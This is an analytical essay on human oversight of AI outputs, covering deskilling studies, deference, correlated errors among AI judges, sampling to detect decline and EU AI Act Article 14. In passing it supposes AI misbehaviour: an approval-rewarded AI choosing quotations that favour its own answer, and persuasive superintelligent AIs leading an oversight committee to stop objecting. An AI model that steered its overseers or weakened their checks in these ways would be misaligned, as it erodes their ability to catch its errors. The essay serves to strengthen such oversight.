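The best randomised evidence that relying on AI weakens people's own performance comes from experiments on arithmetic. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the fraction experiments, some participants had an AI assistant that already had the solution to each problem. After about a dozen problems, the assistant disappeared without warning,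 and everyone solved three more problems unaided.

In the first experiment, people who had lost the AI solved 57% of those problems, compared with 74% for people who had never had it. But this comparison was flawed because Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants with the AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. The second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, used a test beforehand instead. The difference shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant. People who had lost the AI also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could have been due to chance.

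Most of the loss seemed to be among the 61% who said they had mainly used the AI to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. People chose how to use it, so this doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the drop. The sessions lasted only 10 to 15 minutes, and the people without AI had just practised on a dozen problems, so the result may reflect missed practice more than the loss of an existing skill.

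#### Colonoscopy

The best-known evidence from professionals is a study by Budzyń and colleagues, reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025). It covered 19 doctors, with an average of 28 years of experience, who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that flags possible growths on the screen, but they still did some examinations without it. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 from the three months after.

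The study didn't randomly assign doctors to be exposed to AI, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Zhou points out that the patients seen after the AI was introduced included fewer women and received more sedation. Adjusting for such differences didn't eliminate the fall, but other differences probably remained. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent looking for growths, which could matter a great deal.

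Venet Osmani, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 over the same period, so the doctors may simply have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might only have changed their habits.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a related explanation. When a tool takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. They consider this harmful only if nobody maintains the skills that people need when the tool fails, and recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off. In a reply published alongside, Budzyń and two co-authors called their own study "hypothesis-generating"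 and asked for trials that could settle the matter.

A longer study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one centre for three years and compared 4,712 matched patients, half examined with AI. Without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. This study was also observational. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the team says that studies of the question differ too much to allow a definite conclusion.

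Even if people's unaided skill does decline, they may do better as long as they have the AI. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. The share in which doctors found adenomas rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the sites that received AI devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. Similarly, if an evaluator defers on every question, their verdicts stay as accurate as the AI's however much their own skill declines, so nobody would notice the decline until the AI got worse or the evaluator had to judge without it.

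There is less evidence about evaluators of AI outputs, and it points the other way. The raters in the fact-checking study came from the same pool over several rounds, and their unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Many had worked with AI help in between. Practice at judging seems to have outweighed any harm from that help, though Jain and colleagues didn't set out to measure how reliance affects skill.

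### Asking for the evaluator's verdict first

One simple remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite 2021 experiments by Buçinca and others in which measures of this kind reduced over-reliance. But people can also become attached to a verdict they have just given. Suppose the evaluator in the running example records a verdict first and then keeps it in a third of the 34 disagreements, chosen more or less at random. They will correct about 2 of the AI's errors but reject about 9 of its right answers, and their score will fall from 90 to about 83.

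Some other measures against over-reliance have had this side effect in practice. According to Jain and colleagues, explanations that set out the case for more than one answer made people follow wrong advice less but also ignore right advice more.

Evaluators could avoid the problem by recording a verdict, never revising it, and letting a fixed rule combine it with the AI's. The fact-checking study divided its sentences this way in the first round. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that a similar method worked in medicine. Researchers combined more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases, and mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone because the two made different mistakes. A verdict that the AI hasn't influenced is also valuable for oversight, even when it doesn't change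 the combined answer.

### Showing evidence without a verdict

In the fact-checking study, showing raters the search results and the quotations the AI had picked out, but not its reasoning or verdict, helped them most. This was the only form of help that raised accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong. The quotations may have been useful even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

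When raters had quotations to help them and each sentence received several ratings, the majority verdict on the 280 hard sentences was right 84.5% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help. Practice may explain part of that improvement, because the raters with quotations worked later than the ones without. In a still later round with unaided raters, the overall accuracy was 90.3%.

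The method suits questions that quotations can settle. It would help less when the evaluator can't tell what a quotation implies or whether the AI has left out a more important one. An AI rewarded for approval could also learn to pick quotations that favour its answer.

#### Splitting the question into parts

Xu and colleagues tried a different way of keeping people from relying on a finished verdict. The AI broke each question into smaller ones, people answered those on which it was unsure, and the AI combined the answers. This raised people's accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but lowered it by 42 on graduate-level science questions. These figures are rough because they come from a small set of hard questions spread over eight sources.

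Having the AI divide the task into smaller questions did not help detect deception, because the AI divided up the topic of the conversation instead of the question of whether the assistant was being deceptive. Given a conversation about gardening, it produced small questions about gardening and none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. An evaluator who relies on an AI to decide what needs checking may therefore miss the most important check.

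### Showing calibrated confidence

The fact-checker's confidence was fairly well calibrated, and raters were told in the interface that they could read it as the chance that the AI was right. Yet on the sentences that the AI got wrong, raters who saw its verdict and confidence did worse than unaided raters, even though its confidence in those verdicts never exceeded about 62%. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that displaying confidence made no significant difference across the older experiments.

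Words may work better than numbers. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording of the model's explanations to reflect its internal confidence, the calibration and discrimination gaps both narrowed, and people judged more accurately whether the model was right. The fact-checking study measured whether people's own verdicts were right, which is a more demanding test.

So far, the AI's confidence has been more useful for deciding which questions go to a person at all. This requires confidence to be higher when the AI is right. It wasn't on the deception questions in Xu and colleagues' study, where an overseer would most want a warning.

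### Two AIs arguing opposite sides

In debate, a method safety researchers have proposed for supervising AI more capable than its judges, two AIs argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Jain and colleagues tested a simple version in which raters saw one full argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. Raters who saw only one of these arguments followed it too readily. Adding the second argument removed that tendency, but also removed the benefit of seeing an argument. Raters who saw both did no better than unaided raters, and significantly worse than those who saw only quotations. They may have ignored both arguments.

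Earlier experiments on debate have had mixed results. Jain and colleagues conclude from them that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, for instance because only they can read the text in question. In the fact-checking study, the raters could search the web themselves, and the debate had only one turn, so neither side could answer the other. A longer debate would let the judge see which side can meet the other's objections. Goldman called this indirect support, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would have helped.

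### When help stops helping

The same remedies can stop working as evaluators improve. In the last round of the fact-checking study, with about 470 people in each group, the search results and quotations no longer made a detectable difference. Showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate on the hard sentences than raters with no help. A developer who had tested the interface only once, on new raters, would have kept using it after it became harmful. The AI changes too, and if it became more reliable, raters would know better than it did on fewer sentences.

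## What deference does to independent oversight

Developers and users also rely on the evaluator's approval, and they need it to provide evidence that they couldn't get from the AI's answer alone. An evaluator who defers to the AI may form accurate beliefs without providing any such evidence.

### When a second opinion adds evidence

Goldman worked out when a novice choosing between two rival human experts has reason to side with the one most others in the field support. Suppose one of the rivals is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, since they share all his opinions, but their agreement gives the novice no further reason to believe him, however many there are. Rumours are similar when everyone who repeats one heard it from the same person.

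The proof uses Bayes' rule. Suppose a source, X, makes a claim, and a second person, Y, agrees. Y's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

P(Y agrees | X made the claim and it is true) / P(Y agrees | X made the claim and it is false).

If this ratio is 1, Y's agreement adds no evidence that X is right, and Y is what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector of X. This can happen even if Y doesn't always copy X. If Y goes along with X on 80% of questions, regardless of whether X is right, the ratio is still 1. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong.

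In the running example, the AI is right 90% of the time, so the odds that an answer is correct start at 9 to 1. An independent evaluator approves 70% of the AI's correct answers and 30% of its errors, so approval multiplies the odds by 7/3, to 21 to 1, which is a 95% chance that the answer is correct. A deferring evaluator approves every answer, so approval leaves the chance at 90%. If an evaluator defers on a random half of the questions and judges the rest alone, approval raises the chance to 92%. Approval from three independent evaluators raises it to 99%, while approval from a thousand deferring evaluators leaves it at 90%.

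Y can get a ratio above 1 without avoiding X altogether. Goldman mentions eyewitnesses who each saw the event, but also someone who listens to X's reasons, thinks of objections X never considered, and finds that the objections fail. An evaluator can therefore read the AI's explanation and still provide evidence, if they would probably have rejected a bad explanation.

### What disagreements are good for

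Out of 100 answers, the independent evaluator disputes 7 of the 10 errors and 27 of the 90 correct answers. Overruling the AI in every dispute would reduce accuracy from 90% to 70%. The disputes are more useful for choosing which answers to check more closely. The 34 disputed answers contain 7 errors, while a random 34 would contain 3.4 on average. If the closer check always finds the truth, 97 of the final answers are right.

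A specialist who takes a closer look at the disputes helps if they settle more than 79% of them correctly, because the AI is already right in 79%. If the specialist gets 95% of them right, the final accuracy would be just over 95%. But if an evaluator defers on everything, there are no disputes for the specialist to settle.

A developer can also use independent verdicts to detect that the AI has become less reliable. Suppose an update cuts the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%. It will then agree with the independent evaluator on 54% of questions instead of 66%. If the developer investigates whenever the two agree on 75 or fewer of 130 questions, it will catch the drop about 82% of the time and raise a false alarm about 3% of the time. An evaluator that defers agrees with the AI on every question before and after the update, so the developer can't detect the drop from its verdicts.

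Settling the disputes makes the fall much easier to see, because confirmed errors rise from 7 to 28 per 100 verdicts. An alarm set at 6 confirmed errors in 30 verdicts would catch the fall about 88% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. Smaller declines are harder to spot. If reliability fell only to 80%, agreement would fall only to 62%, and a developer counting agreements alone would need about 1,100 verdicts to detect the change.

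### Whether followers ever count

David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman relied on the false principle that people who merely follow someone else never add to the evidence. His main point is that followers may know whom to follow. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, recount his example of a weather forecaster whose predictions sensible people accept because they know the forecaster's record. These people may be bad at predicting the weather but good at judging who can predict it, so their belief in the forecast gives a newcomer some reason to believe it too.

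Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds this persuasive and describes how it applies to climate change. Even if most climate scientists relied on a few colleagues for the claim that humans are warming the planet, they would know which colleagues deserved that trust.

How much an outsider learns from the evaluator's deference depends on what the outsider already knows about the AI. Everyone in the running example knows that the AI is right 90% of the time, so learning that the evaluator defers to it adds nothing. But suppose an outsider thinks the AI is equally likely to be one that is right 90% of the time or one that is right 60% of the time. The outsider should then be 75% confident in its answers. Suppose the evaluator studies track records, and has an 80% chance of deferring to the better AI and a 20% chance of deferring to the worse one. If the outsider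 hears that the evaluator defers, the chance that this is the better AI rises to 80%, and the outsider's confidence in its answers rises to 84%.

Coady also objects that Goldman's formal argument makes an illegitimate assumption. As Alves and Posselt explain it, Goldman assumes that the probability of the claim stays the same when the novice learns that a follower also believes it. But Goldman's ratio gives the same 84% here. From the outsider's point of view, the evaluator follows the AI in 56% of the cases where it is right and 32% of those where it is wrong, because a wrong answer is more likely to come from the worse AI. The ratio is 1.75, so this evaluator isn't a non-discriminating reflector. Coady is right that followers can add evidence, but his example is consistent with Goldman's mathematics.

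Barnett's *Belief Dependence* makes a similar distinction. If Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam after confirming that she is good at logic, his copying is some evidence of her reliability, but it is no evidence if he would have copied her no matter what. On Barnett's account, an additional opinion adds no evidence if one could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions already known.

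How the AI won the evaluator's trust therefore matters to the outsider too. If "trust me" would have worked just as well for the worse AI, the outsider learns nothing from the evaluator's deference and should stay at 75%. If the trust is warranted, meaning that the evaluator would have trusted a less reliable AI less, the outsider can learn from it how reliable the AI is in general. The outsider can't use the evaluator's approvals to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and if the AI later gets worse, the approvals will continue until the evaluator checks the AI's record again.

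### Agreement among experts who think for themselves

Dellsén tries to prove a more general result, that agreement among experts is stronger evidence when the experts are more autonomous, meaning less directly influenced by each other's opinions. He measures how much the members of a group depend on each other by taking the chance that they all accept a claim and dividing it by what that chance would be if they accepted it independently. He then compares two groups of the same size under two conditions:

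1. Each expert has a counterpart in the other group who is equally likely to accept the claim overall, whether or not it is true.
2. If the claim is true, both groups are equally likely to accept it unanimously.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a claim is true, given that everyone in a group accepts it, is

P(claim is true) × P(all accept | claim is true) / P(all accept).

The second condition makes the numerator the same for both groups. Under the first condition, the less dependent group is less likely to agree overall, so its denominator is smaller and its agreement is stronger evidence.

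The second condition fails for the AI and its evaluator. If the claim is true, both accept it 63% of the time when the evaluator judges alone and 90% of the time when it defers. But Dellsén also proves the result under a weaker condition, that the more dependent group must exceed the other by a larger factor in dependence than in its chance of agreeing on the truth. Per 100 claims, deferring raises correct agreements from 63 to 90, a factor of 1.43, and all agreements from 66 to 100, a factor of 1.52. The weaker condition therefore holds, and 95% of agreements are correct when the evaluator judges alone, compared with 90% when it defers.

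Wright (2024) objects in *The Value of Independence between Experts* that the second condition isn't a neutral way to make the groups comparable. Dependent groups agree more often, so if they don't agree more often on true claims, all their extra agreement must be on false ones. If both groups were instead assumed to be equally likely to agree on a false claim, the same algebra would show that the more dependent group was the better guide. Dellsén replied that he was comparing only groups that already agree, and that it therefore doesn't matter whether dependence helps people reach correct agreement. But the value of an existing agreement still depends on how likely the group was to agree on something false.

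Suppose an evaluator learns from the AI's arguments and now accepts 85 of its 90 correct answers and still only 3 of its 10 errors. They agree with the AI on 88 questions instead of 66, so the two are more dependent by Dellsén's measure. But an approved answer is also more likely to be right (97%, up from 95%). Goldman's ratio gives the right result here because it compares how often the evaluator accepts right and wrong answers, and doesn't count all influence as a loss.

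Wright has a different argument for autonomy. Experts who know different things can raise different objections, and a group that considers more objections is less likely to accept a false claim. Someone who accepts a claim on a colleague's word doesn't use their own knowledge to check it. In the running example, deferring raises the number of errors that both accept from 3 to 10. The argument works only if the experts differ, since ten identical experts who each decide alone are like one person checking the same evidence ten times. Wright would therefore choose an economist, an experimenter and a sociologist over three economists from the same central bank.

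### Believing the AI while recording an independent verdict

These arguments seem to ask the evaluator to ignore good evidence. If the AI is right more often than the evaluator, the evaluator would be irrational to believe their own verdict in a dispute just so that outsiders could learn from it.

Dellsén avoids this conflict by distinguishing belief from acceptance, following the philosopher Jonathan Cohen. Believing something means being disposed to feel that it is true, while accepting it means having a policy of treating it as given in a particular context. A doctor who gives a second opinion can set aside the first doctor's diagnosis and report what the symptoms and test results suggest, even if, all things considered, they believe the first doctor. Jurors must disregard evidence that the police obtained illegally, although it may affect what they privately believe.

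An evaluator could do the same by recording the verdict they reach without the AI's answer in one column and the answer they would act on after seeing it in another. If the evaluator's verdict is "no" and the AI says "yes", the evaluator can write "no" in the first column and "yes" in the second, because they know the AI is right in 79% of disputes. Both entries are honest as long as everyone knows what the columns mean. The final answers are as accurate as the AI's, and the first column still provides independent evidence.

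Dellsén stresses that an evaluator's autonomy mostly benefits other people, while the evaluator does the extra work. He claims only that autonomy always has some value, and that other considerations, such as reaching agreement quickly, can outweigh it.

In practice, the evaluator has to enter the independent verdict before seeing the AI's answer, because they can't choose to be unaffected by the answer even if they choose not to treat it as given. Recording a verdict first can make people cling to it, as noted in the discussion of such experiments, but this does less harm when the recorded verdict doesn't determine the outcome.

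### Judging one answer in ten

Judging every answer independently would use up much of the time that the AI was supposed to save. Suppose instead that, after the AI has answered, a developer picks a random 10% of the questions and asks the evaluator to judge them without seeing the AI's answers. The evaluator defers on the rest.

The evaluator independently judges 100 of 1,000 answers and disputes 34 of them. A specialist settles those disputes and finds 7 errors. The other 3 errors in the sample go unnoticed, as do all 90 errors outside it, so correcting the 7 raises the accuracy of the whole set only from 90% to 90.7%.

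The sample is much more useful for noticing a decline. If the AI's reliability falls to 60%, the developer can usually tell after 1,300 answers from the agreement rate alone, or after 300 if the specialist settles the disputes. With complete deference, nobody would notice even after 10,000 answers. By the 300th answer, the AI will have made about 120 errors instead of the usual 30, so if each error is serious, the developer may want to sample more heavily just after an update.

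#### What the sample misses

The sample can't reveal errors that the evaluator shares with the AI. Suppose the evaluator is still right on 70 questions out of 100, but learned the subject from the same sources as the AI and therefore recognises only 2 of the AI's 10 errors. They accept 68 correct answers and 8 errors, so 68 of the 76 approved answers are right, or 89%. That is slightly worse than the 90% expected without any evaluator, even though this evaluator judges alone and is as accurate as before.

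The agreement rate in that case, 76% over a long period, suggests that the evaluator and the AI share errors. An evaluator who is right 70% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the AI's, would agree with even a perfect AI on only 70% of questions. A developer who took the higher rate as a sign that the AI was improving would be seriously mistaken.

Another limit is that the questions may be too hard for the evaluator. Someone who can only guess between yes and no will agree with an AI half the time, however reliable it is. If the evaluator is right on 55% of questions, the fall in the AI's reliability from 90% to 60% reduces agreement only from 54% to 51%, and a developer would need about 2,200 verdicts to notice it. This kind of oversight is therefore weakest on the questions where people most want an AI's help.

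The evaluator's own skill may also decline. If their accuracy drops from 70% to 55% while the AI's stays at 90%, agreement falls from 66% to 54%, just as it does when the AI's accuracy drops to 60%. The developer can't tell from agreement alone which has become worse, but it can find out by including some questions with independently established answers, which test both.

Judging one question in ten gives the evaluator some practice, but perhaps not the right kind. In a 2026 discussion of handing decisions to AI, one participant argued that people can judge difficult work because they have done similar work themselves. Reviewing an AI's proposals doesn't exercise the ability to make proposals or carry them out, so a reviewer could still sound competent for some time after losing that ability. If this is right, evaluators should also do some of the work from start to finish without the AI.

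### Whether other AIs can supply the independence

A developer who can't find enough capable people could ask other AIs to judge the answers. They are cheap, and the best of them are more accurate than most human evaluators. But using many AIs may add little evidence if they all judge in the same way. Barnett imagines that one person judges a chicken's sex by its head movements and says it is female, while millions of others go by its strut and say it is male. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and everyone applies them perfectly. An onlooker should think the two answers about equally likely, because the millions all use the same method.

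Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how close AI judges come to this. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from or contradicts the other. On each of three datasets they judged 1,000 items, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges make errors whose average correlation is *ρ*, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth as

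*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

Here *ρ* is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they all err on the same items. On the main dataset it was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one, on average. When the nine were unanimous, they were right only 91% of the time.

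Kohli's human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset, which suggests that people share fewer mistakes than models do. The comparison may make the models look slightly worse than they are, because an "error" in this study is a disagreement with the human majority. On an ambiguous sentence, several models could share a reasonable reading that most people didn't choose.

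More capable models don't seem to be more independent of each other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or basic design.

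*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the same formula, the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Three of Google's Gemini models shared about as many errors with each other as models from different companies did, so choosing a judge from a rival company may not help much.

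The correlation among the strongest models on this test hardly changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult weaker models found each question, so it doesn't seem to arise just because some questions are hard for everyone. They don't know the cause. With 400 questions and so few mistakes, the figure of 0.56 is uncertain, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.42 and 0.68.

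These correlations make a large difference in the running example. The table shows how much each judge would add, using correlations from Hossain and colleagues' study for the second AIs.

| Who judges the AI's 100 answers | Errors disputed, out of 10 | Correct answers disputed, out of 90 | Chance an approved answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator who defers | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Independent evaluator, right 70% of the time | 7 | 27 | 95% |
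| Second AI, right 90% of the time, error correlation 0.56 | 4 | 4 | 93% |
| Weaker AI, right 66% of the time, error correlation 0.07 | 6 | 30 | 93% |
| Second AI, right 90% of the time, independent errors | 9 | 9 | 99% |

Approval from a second AI that is right 90% of the time is weaker evidence than approval from an independent person who is right 70% of the time. The second AI is still useful, because half of its disputes are correct. With the costs used before, 1 for a check and 20 for an uncaught error, the total cost is 94 when checking only the person's disputes and about 129 when checking only the second AI's. Checking everything that either disputes lowers the total to about 74, if the person's errors are independent of both AIs'.

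The weaker AI in the table represents the smaller models that Hossain and colleagues tested, which shared few mistakes with the strongest ones. Adding five of these to six stronger models raised the panel's equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the combined panel's majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three models from different companies by themselves. A developer therefore has to decide whether the panel is meant to find the best answer or to show where the answer might be wrong.

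Changing the type of AI may not be enough to make errors independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two decision models, another type of judge, and found that the two types made correlated errors. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study couldn't determine how much of this overlap came from shared training, from reading the instructions too literally, or from disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct answers.

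A better use of AI judges may be to work out when their agreement is unsafe to rely on. *JuryProbe* (2026) does this for panels that judge factual claims without looking anything up. If a panel seems likely to share a blind spot, the method sends the panel's risky approvals to be checked against evidence. An additional AI judge with access to that evidence is closer to Goldman's second eyewitness than one that relies only on its training.

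### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

In 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, distinguished between handing over trust and handing over decisions to AI systems. People hand over trust when the systems could seriously harm them and they rely on the systems not to. They hand over decisions when they let the systems decide, including when a person still approves each decision but in practice just accepts the recommendation. A programmer might trust an AI not to hide security flaws in code but still decide how the program should work.

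One of his examples is an oversight committee in an imagined future, formally in charge of a group of superintelligent AIs that negotiate and carry out a complex treaty with China's AIs. The committee's members raise no objections, because every time they did in the past, the AIs patiently explained why the objection was wrong and the members eventually agreed, so objecting had only wasted time.

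The committee may well be right to accept the AIs' advice, but its approval gives the public no further reason to accept that advice. Its record of mistaken objections is also weaker evidence of the AIs' reliability than it looks, because the members decided they had been wrong only after the AIs persuaded them. The record would look the same if the AIs were merely very persuasive. To tell whether they are, the committee would have to write down its objections before hearing the replies and have someone else decide whether a few of those objections were right.

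One critic found Kokotajlo's terms slippery. The critic argued that a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and its board spends little time watching them, yet nobody would say the board had handed over trust. The critic preferred to ask how much oversight exists, how carefully people have designed the checks, and whether power lies with one AI or several competing ones. Kokotajlo agreed that the analogy was good and asked for better terms, but he wanted to keep the distinction because people defend risky plans by pointing out that humans will still make the important decisions.

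Another critic suggested a third category. If a president makes every decision but bases them all on briefings written by an AI, the AI may have as much control as if it made the decisions itself. The same could happen to an evaluator who judges every answer but relies on the AI for all the relevant facts.

The 10% sample shows why it is still useful to distinguish handing over decisions from handing over trust. The evaluator has handed over almost every decision, but the developer would usually notice a large decline in the AI's reliability, so it isn't trusting the AI entirely. Without the sample, the developer has handed over trust as well. Kokotajlo expects powerful organisations to hand over trust too early and decisions too late. Both could happen if a person approves every answer but never judges one independently, because the organisation still pays for human involvement while trusting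 the AI completely.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses some of this by requiring providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on what the system produces. High-risk uses include deciding whom to hire and who gets credit, but the article doesn't cover rating a chatbot's answers for training.

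The article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had been trained to evaluate AI output critically, and wrong advice still seems to have misled some of them. An overseer can also be fully aware of the bias and free to override the system, yet sensibly defer every time because the system is more reliable. That overseer would have done what the article asks, but their approvals would provide no independent evidence.

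Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately verify any match from a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. A second opinion adds value only if the reviewers would often reject a false match. One way to test this is to slip known false matches into their work and count how many each reviewer rejects and how often both miss the same one.
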